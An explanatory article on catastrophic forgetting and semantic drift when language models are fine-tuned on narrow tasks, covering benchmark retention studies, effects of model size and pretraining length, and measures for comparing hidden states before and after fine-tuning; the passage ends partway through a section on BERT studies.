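# Catastrophic forgetting and semantic drift when language models are fine-tuned on narrow tasks

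## What fine-tuning changes in a language model, and what forgetting means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on a very broad collection of text, which is called pretraining. They, or others who obtain the model, often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset so that it does one job well. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so training it for one job can make it worse at others. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean to the model.

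A model that no longer answers a question correctly may still contain everything it needs to do so. To understand how, we need to know what happens between the input and the answer.

### One word's path through a model

One example of the word "bank" in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) is a sentence about someone who walks along a pond and notices "one of the trees along the bank".

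The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains that the most common way of cutting text into tokens keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. "Bank" is frequent enough to stay whole, but Meta's model Llama-2-7b splits the rarer word "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024), and none of these pieces means anything by itself.

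Each token has a number that picks out one row of a table, the embedding matrix *E*. That row, a list of *d* numbers, is the token embedding. The token "bank" has the same embedding whether it means the side of a pond or a business that lends money.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer makes two additions to it. The attention step adds a weighted sum of information from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, with larger weights where a learned comparison between two positions gives a higher score. A feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, adds its own output to the result. If *x* is the vector that enters the layer and LN is a step that rescales a vector to a standard range, then

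*a* = *x* + Attention(LN(*x*), earlier positions)

*h* = *a* + FeedForward(LN(*a*))

and *h* is the hidden state of "bank" at that layer. Attention is the only route by which "pond" can affect "bank", and it is how the hidden state comes to stand for the edge of some water.

What a hidden state represents depends on its layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe the lower layers as representing the current token and the highest ones as usually representing the next, since that is what the model has to predict. Measurements show a less regular pattern. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the input token from its hidden state. Their accuracy was high in the earliest layers, dropped in the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. For words split into several tokens, *Token Erasure* found that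 information about the individual tokens fades from the last token's hidden state within the early layers, and interprets this as a trace of the model assembling the word. A claim that fine-tuning has changed "the representation of a word" therefore needs to specify the layer.

The output head, at the top of the model, is a matrix *U* with one column per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the last hidden state by *U* gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the position of "bank", these are the probabilities of each token coming right after "bank".

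Full fine-tuning can change all of the weights along this path: the embedding matrix, the attention and feed-forward matrices, the adjustable parts of the rescaling steps, and the output head. It normally doesn't change the vocabulary or how text is split into tokens. Methods that need fewer resources, such as LoRA, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The model computes hidden states afresh for every text, so fine-tuning changes them only by changing the weights that produce them.

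Fine-tuning can therefore shift the hidden states of words that never occur in the fine-tuning data, because they pass through the same attention and feed-forward weights as all the others. Training also changes their columns in the output matrix *U* more directly. Softmax makes tokens compete for probability, so each training step adjusts every token's column in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and its target, which is one for the right token and zero for the rest. In many models, *U* is the transpose of the input embedding matrix *E*, so these updates change the input embeddings too. If the two matrices are separate, an absent word's input embedding stays roughly the same, but its hidden states can still shift in every layer above.

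### Pretraining, fine-tuning and narrow tasks

In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define pretraining as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same procedure on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, so the model learns to reproduce those answers.

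Many tasks fit this pattern. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence", then the sentence, then "is:", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Suppose a film website fine-tunes a model on fifty thousand reviews, each followed by one of those two words. This task is narrow because its data cover only a small part of what was in the pretraining data, and they never require any output other than those two words.

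Now somebody asks the same model to write a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the model replies "negative".

That reply might not be a problem for the website, but we can learn very little from it about what has happened to the model, partly because research on fine-tuning deals with two rather different kinds of model.

### Encoder models and generative models

Much of the early work on what fine-tuning does inside a language model used BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once and produces a vector for each token, using the words on both sides of it. It learned in pretraining by guessing masked words, and researchers mostly use it to classify texts rather than write them.

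Fine-tuning BERT usually involves giving it a new output layer. The part that predicted masked words is then no longer used, so researchers have looked at the hidden states to see what survives. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version on, among other tasks, a collection of over 433,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The new layer predicted the label from the last hidden state of a marker token at the start of each input. Merchant and colleagues concluded that linguistic information can remain available in the hidden states even when the model's predictions do not use it.

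GPT, Claude and Llama are decoders, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token from only the preceding ones. Fine-tuning normally keeps their output head, so one can ask for the letter before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. This makes forgetting visible in a decoder's output, whereas a BERT whose output head has been replaced with one for new labels doesn't allow the same comparison. The BERT studies are good evidence that a model can stop using information that is still available in it, but weak evidence about how much a present-day generative model loses, because the size, the pretraining objective and the treatment of the output head all differ.

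### Catastrophic forgetting

Research on catastrophic forgetting dates back to at least 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth round. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list gradually, which is why the network's sudden forgetting seemed to need its own name. McCloskey and Cohen attributed it to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. However, their network had no pretraining,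 and French also reports work in which the interference disappeared when a network was first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain. We therefore can't predict what will happen to a language model from the arithmetic results alone.

### Three things that can be lost

The early experiments counted an item as forgotten based only on whether the network's output was too far from the answer it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French describes, instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items. Relearning was often very quick, even when the network's output had shown no trace of them. Later studies found deeper forgetting, so the landlord's letter could be a case of either kind.

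At a minimum, fine-tuning has changed the model's output. The model now gives "negative" a high probability where it used to begin a letter with "Dear Sir". A small adjustment to the output head could cause this without changing any hidden state. A lower score on a letter-writing test therefore shows only that the output has changed.

Fine-tuning may also make information unreadable from the hidden states. For example, they may once have encoded that the text was a request, or that a letter to a landlord should be polite, but no longer do. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model is kept frozen. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is there, though the model may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a different classifier, or the same one at another layer, might have succeeded.

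Alternatively, the information may no longer be stored in the weights. Researchers usually test this by changing the prompt, or retraining the model briefly on a handful of letters, and checking whether the ability returns faster than a model that never had it could learn it. If it does, some of the information survived, and some researchers call this spurious forgetting. If it does not, that is strong but not conclusive evidence of real loss, since a different prompt or different retraining might have worked.

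These losses can occur at different times. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained an 8-layer model on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step, but its hidden states still distinguished coherent French from shuffled French until after that step. When the team put French back into the training data early on, the model recovered it immediately; when they waited until the hidden states had deteriorated, it relearned French markedly less well. The model is small and its fine-tuning data were a slice of its pretraining data, so the timing can't be assumed to hold in other cases, but a single example is enough to prove that the losses are separable.

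Hidden states can move, which is called representation drift, without any of these kinds of loss. Suppose fine-tuning applied the same rotation *R* to every vector *h* that enters the output head, and applied the inverse rotation to the head. The scores would be (*hR*)(*R*ᵀ*U*) = *hU*, so the model would behave exactly as before even though every vector had moved. Real fine-tuning is never this exact, but the possibility explains why *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separately measures how far the hidden states of named entities move on average and how far the entities rearrange relative to one another. Only the rearrangement changes which entities the model treats as similar.

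### What semantic drift means

Semantic drift here means a change in what words or inputs mean to a model, as shown by which vectors lie closest to theirs, which senses the model distinguishes, or how it uses them. The clearest cases of changed use come from models trained on a reward. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had one model describe a picture so that another could pick it out, and rewarded both when the choice was right. One of the describing models came to use "tree" for the ground. They distinguish this from structural drift, where the grammar decays, and from pragmatic drift, where a sentence is fluent and true but the two models interpret it in a way only they share.

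Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use a toy game to show why a reward permits semantic drift. An instructor sees a shape and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then presses a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so a pair that consistently uses "push red" for the blue button scores as well as a pair that uses the words in their English sense. In the simplest version of the game, if the executor initially obeys "push red" 60% of the time and the instructor picks the proper message 30% of the time, the two probabilities add up to less than one, and Jacob and colleagues prove that training then ends with the meanings swapped.

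Supervised fine-tuning gives a model text to imitate as well as a goal, which limits how far its language can drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the average KL divergence of a model's text from human text, that is, how far its probabilities for whole passages lie from those of human writers. They prove that training which rewards only correct final answers sets no upper bound on this drift, because it leaves the reasoning before the answer unconstrained. Supervised fine-tuning does set a bound, but the theorem shows only that it is finite, not that it is low. The theorem also covers only the text a model produces, so a supervised model can stay well under the bound and still lose abilities or rearrange its vectors.

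Other researchers use "semantic drift" differently. In work on classifiers that learn new classes in stages, it means the shift in the features of old classes as training goes on, which is the same as representation drift. Examples include *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Yu, Twardowski and colleagues, 2020) and *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025). *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to long generated texts that wander away from their subject. The researchers had Llama-2-70B write 500 short biographies and found that it tended to put its correct facts first and its false ones afterwards. The weights stay fixed while a model writes, so this kind of drift can also occur in a model that has never been fine-tuned.

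## Benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning

The most common way to look for forgetting is to give a model a test unrelated to the new task both before and after fine-tuning. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A common choice is MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on science, the humanities and social science.

If *S* is the model's score, two differences describe the result:

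gain on the new task = *S*new(after) − *S*new(before)

change in retention = *S*old(after) − *S*old(before)

Suppose the film website's model goes from 80% to 95% on reviews, and from 60% to 48% on a general knowledge test with four options. The gain is 15 points and the change in retention is −12 points. The model has kept 48/60, or 80%, of its old general knowledge score. But guessing would earn 25%, so the model's score fell from 35 points above chance to 23, which means it kept 66% of its margin over guessing. Correcting for chance matters a lot with weak models, whose scores start close to chance.

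In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Yang, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with four billion weights, on decimal arithmetic. The training answers followed a set template and ended in a number with four decimal places.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal arithmetic (the new task) | 3.8 | 56.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 38.3 |
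| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.2 | 66.1 |

After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy reached 100% on addition and subtraction but fell from 2.5% to 1.2% on multiplication. Its AIME score dropped by nearly half.

### Two early studies

Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, ran a similar experiment on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained it for 50 passes over 21,838 additions and subtractions, then tested it on five language tasks. Each task needs its own output layer, so they fine-tuned the arithmetic model again on each task before scoring it. The last column below gives the approximate score of a model with no ability at the task.

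| Task | Original model | After arithmetic | No ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Is the review favourable? (SST-2) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with the correct answers, MNLI and SST-2 scores are accuracies, and the MRPC score is the average of accuracy and F1. F1 combines the share of paraphrases the model finds with the share of its paraphrase labels that are correct.

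Sharma and colleagues concluded that the model had lost its grammatical judgement but kept much of its ability to recognise paraphrases. The paraphrase result is weaker than it looks, because about 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases. A model that always answers "paraphrase" therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81, which average to about 0.75. Sentiment is a much better example of an ability that survived.

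The zero for grammar is striking because the model had just been trained on thousands of labelled sentences for that task, so a wrong answer format can't explain the score. The score still doesn't prove that the information was gone, since the second round of fine-tuning may have gone badly from that starting point, and the averages come from only two runs.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several generative models on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in a score, averaged over the *N* = 5 stages of training:

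FG = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*₀ − *S*ₘ)/*S*₀

where *S*₀ is the original score and *S*ₘ is the score after task *m*. On MMLU, FG was 9.5% for BLOOMZ with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the version with 7.1 billion. The two sizes in between fell in order, so it seemed that larger models forget more.

On MMLU, the smallest model's score fell from 27.2% to 23.8% after fine-tuning, and the largest model's fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near the 25% expected from guessing, as Luo and colleagues noticed. The largest model had started about eight points above chance and the smallest about two, so the difference in their declines mostly reflects how much each model knew before fine-tuning.

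Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. After both models were fine-tuned on five narrow tasks in sequence, LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca's fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. This suggests that broad instruction training protects a model from forgetting during later narrow training, though the comparison used only one order of the five tasks.

### Counting individual answers

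An average score can stay the same while the model forgets some things and learns others. Here are invented results for a test of 100 questions:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model scores 60% both before and after fine-tuning, but it now fails a quarter of the questions it used to get right. If those questions are about history and the ones it newly gets right are about algebra, the model has become less useful to a history teacher.

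Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the two kinds of change separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. Both are 15% in the table.

The comparison covered almost 30 pairs of models, each made up of a released model and the model its developers started from. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, for example, lost 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%, so its average score barely changed. It lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% in the Knowledge category, and lost 6.2% and gained 17.8% in mathematics.

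These figures include a correction for lucky guesses. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess it correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, which looks like forgetting. Suppose the model picks at random among *k* options whenever it doesn't know. It then makes *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so if its accuracy is *a*, lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of its answers. With four options and 60% accuracy, this is 40%/3, or 13.3%. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the share of wrong answers after fine-tuning, here 40%, and subtract the result, 5.3%, from the 15%. That leaves 9.7% as forgetting.

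This correction can be too small. Lucky guesses happen only on questions the model doesn't know, so if the model guesses again on those questions after fine-tuning, it will get 75% of them wrong, not the 40% that the correction assumes. A model that had learned and forgotten nothing would then show 10% forgetting before the correction and 4.7% after it.

Real models seem to be more consistent than that. Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion weights, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% after its last round of training, which Harmon and colleagues suspect hardly changed it. Chance can therefore explain very little of a figure like 23.4%, but it might explain a fair part of a small one, especially in a weaker model that guesses more often.

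### Model size and the length of fine-tuning

The same counts show a different relationship between model size and forgetting from the early results. The table below shows the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 models, as a percentage of all questions. The figures in brackets show it as a percentage of what the model knew before fine-tuning, after adjusting for lucky guesses.

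| Weights | Instruction tuning | Further pretraining on code | Fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.5 (17%) | 6.8 (13%) | – |
| 7 billion | 8.2 (14%) | 7.6 (13%) | 7.7 (12%) |
| 14 billion | 8.0 (11%) | 8.0 (11%) | 5.3 (7%) |
| 32 billion | 6.7 (9%) | 6.4 (9%) | 3.9 (5%) |

As a share of what they knew, larger models forgot less under all three kinds of training.

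It would be nice if that settled it. But Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2 models on a set of reasoning questions called Open-Platypus, and the version with 7 billion weights fell from 40.5% to 31.1% on MMLU while the one with 13 billion fell from 48.2% to 28.2%. The larger model ended up below the smaller one, so its higher starting score can't be the whole explanation. (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion, lost nothing, but it had started at 23.2%.)

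The findings may disagree because Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every model size, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, affect forgetting by themselves. Harmon and colleagues examined models that developers had tuned for release and presumably checked for this sort of damage. Larger models seem to forget less when the training settings suit them, but size alone doesn't guarantee this.

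Forgetting also depends on how different the new task is from the old ones. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell by 7 points after fine-tuning on Open-Platypus and by 17 points, to below chance, after fine-tuning on sentence-simplification exercises.

Most of the forgetting may happen early in fine-tuning. *FOREVER* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on a long sequence of tasks and tracked its loss on tasks it had already learned. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answers, and it rose about seven times faster per step early in training than later. If this holds more widely, stopping halfway prevents much less than half of the forgetting.

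More data doesn't always mean more forgetting. Harmon and colleagues compared three models fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The one fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions forgot 7.7%, and OpenThinker3, fine-tuned on far more data from a mix of subjects, forgot 8.4%. The third, fine-tuned on a large amount of programming data alone, forgot 17.7%. The models differ in other ways, but Harmon and colleagues point to narrow data as a likely cause of the high forgetting in models like the third.

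### The length of pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

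To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more damage the same noise did. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. If *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, the loss on general text after fine-tuning is

*L*after(*T*) = *L*before(*T*) + *D*(*T*)

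where *D* is the damage. As *T* grows, *L*before falls and *D* rises. At some point *D* starts to rise faster than *L*before falls, and from then on more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. When Springer and colleagues instead chose the best learning rate for each new task, this still happened with four of the six tasks.

The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900, so we can't tell from these results whether a model like that would be past the turning point.

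Two papers from 2026 suggest that the way pretraining ends matters as much as its length. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to a fully pretrained model:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

The curvature measures how quickly the pretraining loss bends upwards in the direction fine-tuning moves the weights. If two models have the same pretraining loss but one has ten times the curvature, the same small step will increase that model's loss ten times as much.

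Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the pretrained model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this also raises the curvature of the loss, and that this is why long pretraining makes models fragile. Consistent with this, Watts and colleagues found that models forgot least when the learning rate fell over only the last 5% of pretraining, the shortest period they tried, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning.

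They also tested a training method that targets low curvature directly. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the best correction from there, and applies it to the original weights. For a model with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same performance on code. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. On OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, using the method for another 50 billion reduced the drop in benchmark scores after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. Long pretraining therefore doesn't have to make a model fragile, at least at these sizes.

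### Why a score falls

After fine-tuning, a model can fail a question it used to get right because it answers in a different format, prefers a different answer, or no longer has the knowledge, and each of these lowers the score in the same way.

Wrongly formatted answers can account for much of the drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning. After its arithmetic training, Qwen3-4B scored 26 points lower on ARC-Challenge, and the share of questions it answered in the required format fell from 98.1% to 73.3%. If the benchmark counted every answer in another format as wrong, the model's accuracy on properly formatted answers fell only from 94% to 90%. Format would then explain most of the drop, unless the questions the model still answered in the required format were also the easier ones.

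Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found similar failures. Models trained on code would put an answer inside a program, or reply with a number when the test required the letter next to it. When the researchers showed these models a few worked examples before each question, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared. They also tested OpenMath2, a model trained specifically for mathematics. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, 17.1% of its answers went from right to wrong and only 6.9% went from wrong to right. Training on mathematics seems unlikely to have removed that much mathematical knowledge.

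A changed preference means the model can still produce the right answer but does so less often. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B try each AIME problem eight times before and after fine-tuning. Its average score fell from 72.9% to 38.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once stayed at 80%.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show with a simple model how supervised fine-tuning can produce this kind of change. Suppose a model gives its old kind of output with probability β and the new kind with probability 1 − β, and that the two kinds never overlap. If the training data contain only the new kind, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises is

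log(1/(1 − β)) + (how far the model's new outputs are from the data)

The first term shrinks as β shrinks, so training pushes β towards zero. The old outputs enter the formula only through β. The model could still have a perfect version of its old behaviour but never use it, and it would then score zero on any test of that behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish this from a second kind of forgetting, in which the old behaviour itself shifts.

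The model has no prompts, whereas a real language model can use the prompt to distinguish a film review from a request for a letter. It also gives the old and new behaviour separate parameters, although they share weights in a real network. It therefore proves that a score can fall to zero while the old behaviour remains intact, but not that this usually happens.

The MATH-500 results look more like lost knowledge. Before the arithmetic training, Qwen3-4B solved 98.4% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Afterwards it solved 84.6%, or 69 fewer of the 500. But eight attempts are not many, since a model that still had a 5% chance of solving a problem each time would fail all eight about two times in three.

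## Comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning

A test score measures only a model's final output, so it can't show how much the hidden states have changed. To measure that, researchers run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, record the hidden states at each layer, and compare them. This works even for an encoder that no longer has its original output head. But it requires a definition of similarity, and the common definitions differ in what counts as a change.

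### Five measures

For one layer and a sample of *n* tokens, let *h*ᵢ be the hidden state of token *i* in the original model and *h*ᵢ′ its hidden state in the fine-tuned model.

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between a token's two vectors, averaged over all tokens:

average cosine = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ′) / (‖*h*ᵢ‖ ‖*h*ᵢ′‖)

The mean cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning is 1 if every vector still points the same way, 0 if every vector has turned 90 degrees, and −1 if every vector has reversed.

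Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the relations between tokens instead. It takes the cosine between every pair of tokens in the original model, does the same in the fine-tuned model, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation between cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) and cos(*h*ᵢ′, *h*ⱼ′), over all pairs of tokens

Linear CKA, or centred kernel alignment, also compares relations between tokens, but it starts by subtracting each model's average vector from all of that model's vectors. If *X* and *Y* are the resulting tables for the original and the fine-tuned model, with one row per token, then

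CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It equals the cosine between the two models' complete lists of dot products between tokens, which makes it a close relative of RSA. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to follow small models through fine-tuning, comparing the model after each pass over the data with the pretrained one.

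Neighbour overlap is about each token's immediate surroundings. If *N*(*i*) is the set of the *k* tokens closest to token *i* in the original model and *N*′(*i*) is the same set in the fine-tuned model, then

neighbour overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*(*i*) ∩ *N*′(*i*)| / *k*

which is the average share of its neighbours that a token keeps.

Isotropy describes how evenly a single model's vectors fill the space, so one has to calculate it for both models and compare the results. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, use the formula

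*I* = min *F*(*u*) / max *F*(*u*), where *F*(*u*) = Σ exp(*u* · *h*ᵢ)

Here *u* runs over the principal axes of the cloud of vectors. The first axis is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and each later axis is the longest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. A value near 1 means the cloud is about equally long in all directions. A simpler test of isotropy is whether the average cosine between random words is near zero, but Rajaee and Pilehvar consider it unreliable. For example, if half the vectors point east and the other half point west, the average cosine is about zero even though all of them lie on one line.

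### Four words in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two dimensions and we track four words. The table shows where the words start and where they end up after three different changes.

| Word | Original | Rotated | Shifted | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pond | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| river | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| loan | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 4) | (−2, 1) |
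| debt | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, 2) | (2, −1) |

Originally, the two water words are neighbours, as are the two money words. The rotation turns everything by 90 degrees, the shift moves everything up by three, and the scrambling swaps "river" and "debt". The measures give the following results.

| Measure | Rotated | Shifted | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.84 | −0.85 |
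| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Isotropy (originally 0.41) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The rotation gives the lowest average cosine of the three, even though it preserves all distances and angles between the word vectors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned on clean and on noisy data, therefore uses both cosine and CKA. If the noise only rotated the vectors, CKA would stay near 1 no matter how low the cosine fell.

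The shift leaves CKA at 1 because CKA subtracts the average vector first. RSA falls because it uses angles from the origin, which change when the whole cloud moves. Isotropy falls for a similar reason. Along the horizontal axis, *F* is 2*e*² + 2*e*⁻², or 15.0, both before and after the shift. In the upward direction, *F* rises from 6.2 to 124.0. The ratio of the smaller value to the larger therefore falls from 0.41 (6.2/15.0) to 0.12 (15.0/124.0). Subtracting the average vector would bring it back to 0.41.

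Of these changes, only scrambling gives any word a new neighbour. In the CKA formula, *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* both have 16 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the only nonzero entry in *Y*ᵀ*X* is 4. CKA is therefore 4²/(16² + 4²), or about 0.06. The average cosine is higher than after the rotation, because "pond" and "loan" haven't moved. Isotropy doesn't change, because scrambling only rearranges the words among the same four positions.

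None of these numbers shows whether the later layers have adjusted to the change.

### Which layers of BERT change

Merchant and colleagues applied RSA to 5,000 random tokens, which gives about 12.5 million pairs. Besides the sentence-pair task, they fine-tuned BERT on answering questions by marking the answer in a passage (SQuAD), and on dependency parsing, which means identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on. They repeated the procedure with three separately pretrained copies of BERT, because RSA can pick up differences unrelated to a model's behavior.

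Fine-tuning on any of the three tasks barely changed the lowest layers' hidden states on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. After fine-tuning on the sentence-pair task, similarity to the original model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed similar to the original up to layer 7 of 12, then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

To test whether these changes were necessary, the team froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on sentence pairs fell only when they froze the last two layers as well. Question-answering scores dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and it took fewer frozen layers to hurt parsing than either of the other tasks. The team also removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning. Keeping three layers was enough for nearly full performance on sentence pairs, and keeping five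 was enough for question answering, while parsing seemed to need more.

Parsing causes the deepest change, which is a little surprising because pretrained BERT already contains a lot of information about syntax. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building the dependency tree takes additional layers. A task can evidently need extensive changes even when the model already has much of the relevant knowledge.

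The amount of change also depended heavily on the text. For the sentence-pair and question-answering models, the hidden states changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. The Wikipedia result is the relevant one for forgetting, because the abilities at risk are those the model uses on text outside the task. Comparing hidden states only on the task's own data will tend to overstate how much they drift on other text.

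Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, used linear CKA and also found that the changes were concentrated in the upper layers. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks and compared hidden states on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. Attention patterns also changed more in the upper layers. XLNet became more specialised than BERT, with top layers that differed greatly between models fine-tuned on different tasks.

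Both teams suggest that part of this pattern may arise because the error signal can weaken as it travels from the output down through the layers. A simpler explanation is that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the hidden state at layer 12 includes the changes from all the layers below. Drift can therefore build up with depth even if fine-tuning changes every layer's weights by the same amount. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between parsing and the other tasks, which used the same architecture.

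### Preserved or transformed?

Two 2021 studies of encoders seem to contradict each other. One found that fine-tuning largely preserves the original layout of the vectors, and the other found that it causes a "massive change" in local structures.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, sorted hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label, such as noun or verb. If each label has exactly one cluster, one can measure the distance between every pair of labels, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances for *n* labels. The correlation between these distances before and after fine-tuning shows how well the labels have kept their relative positions.

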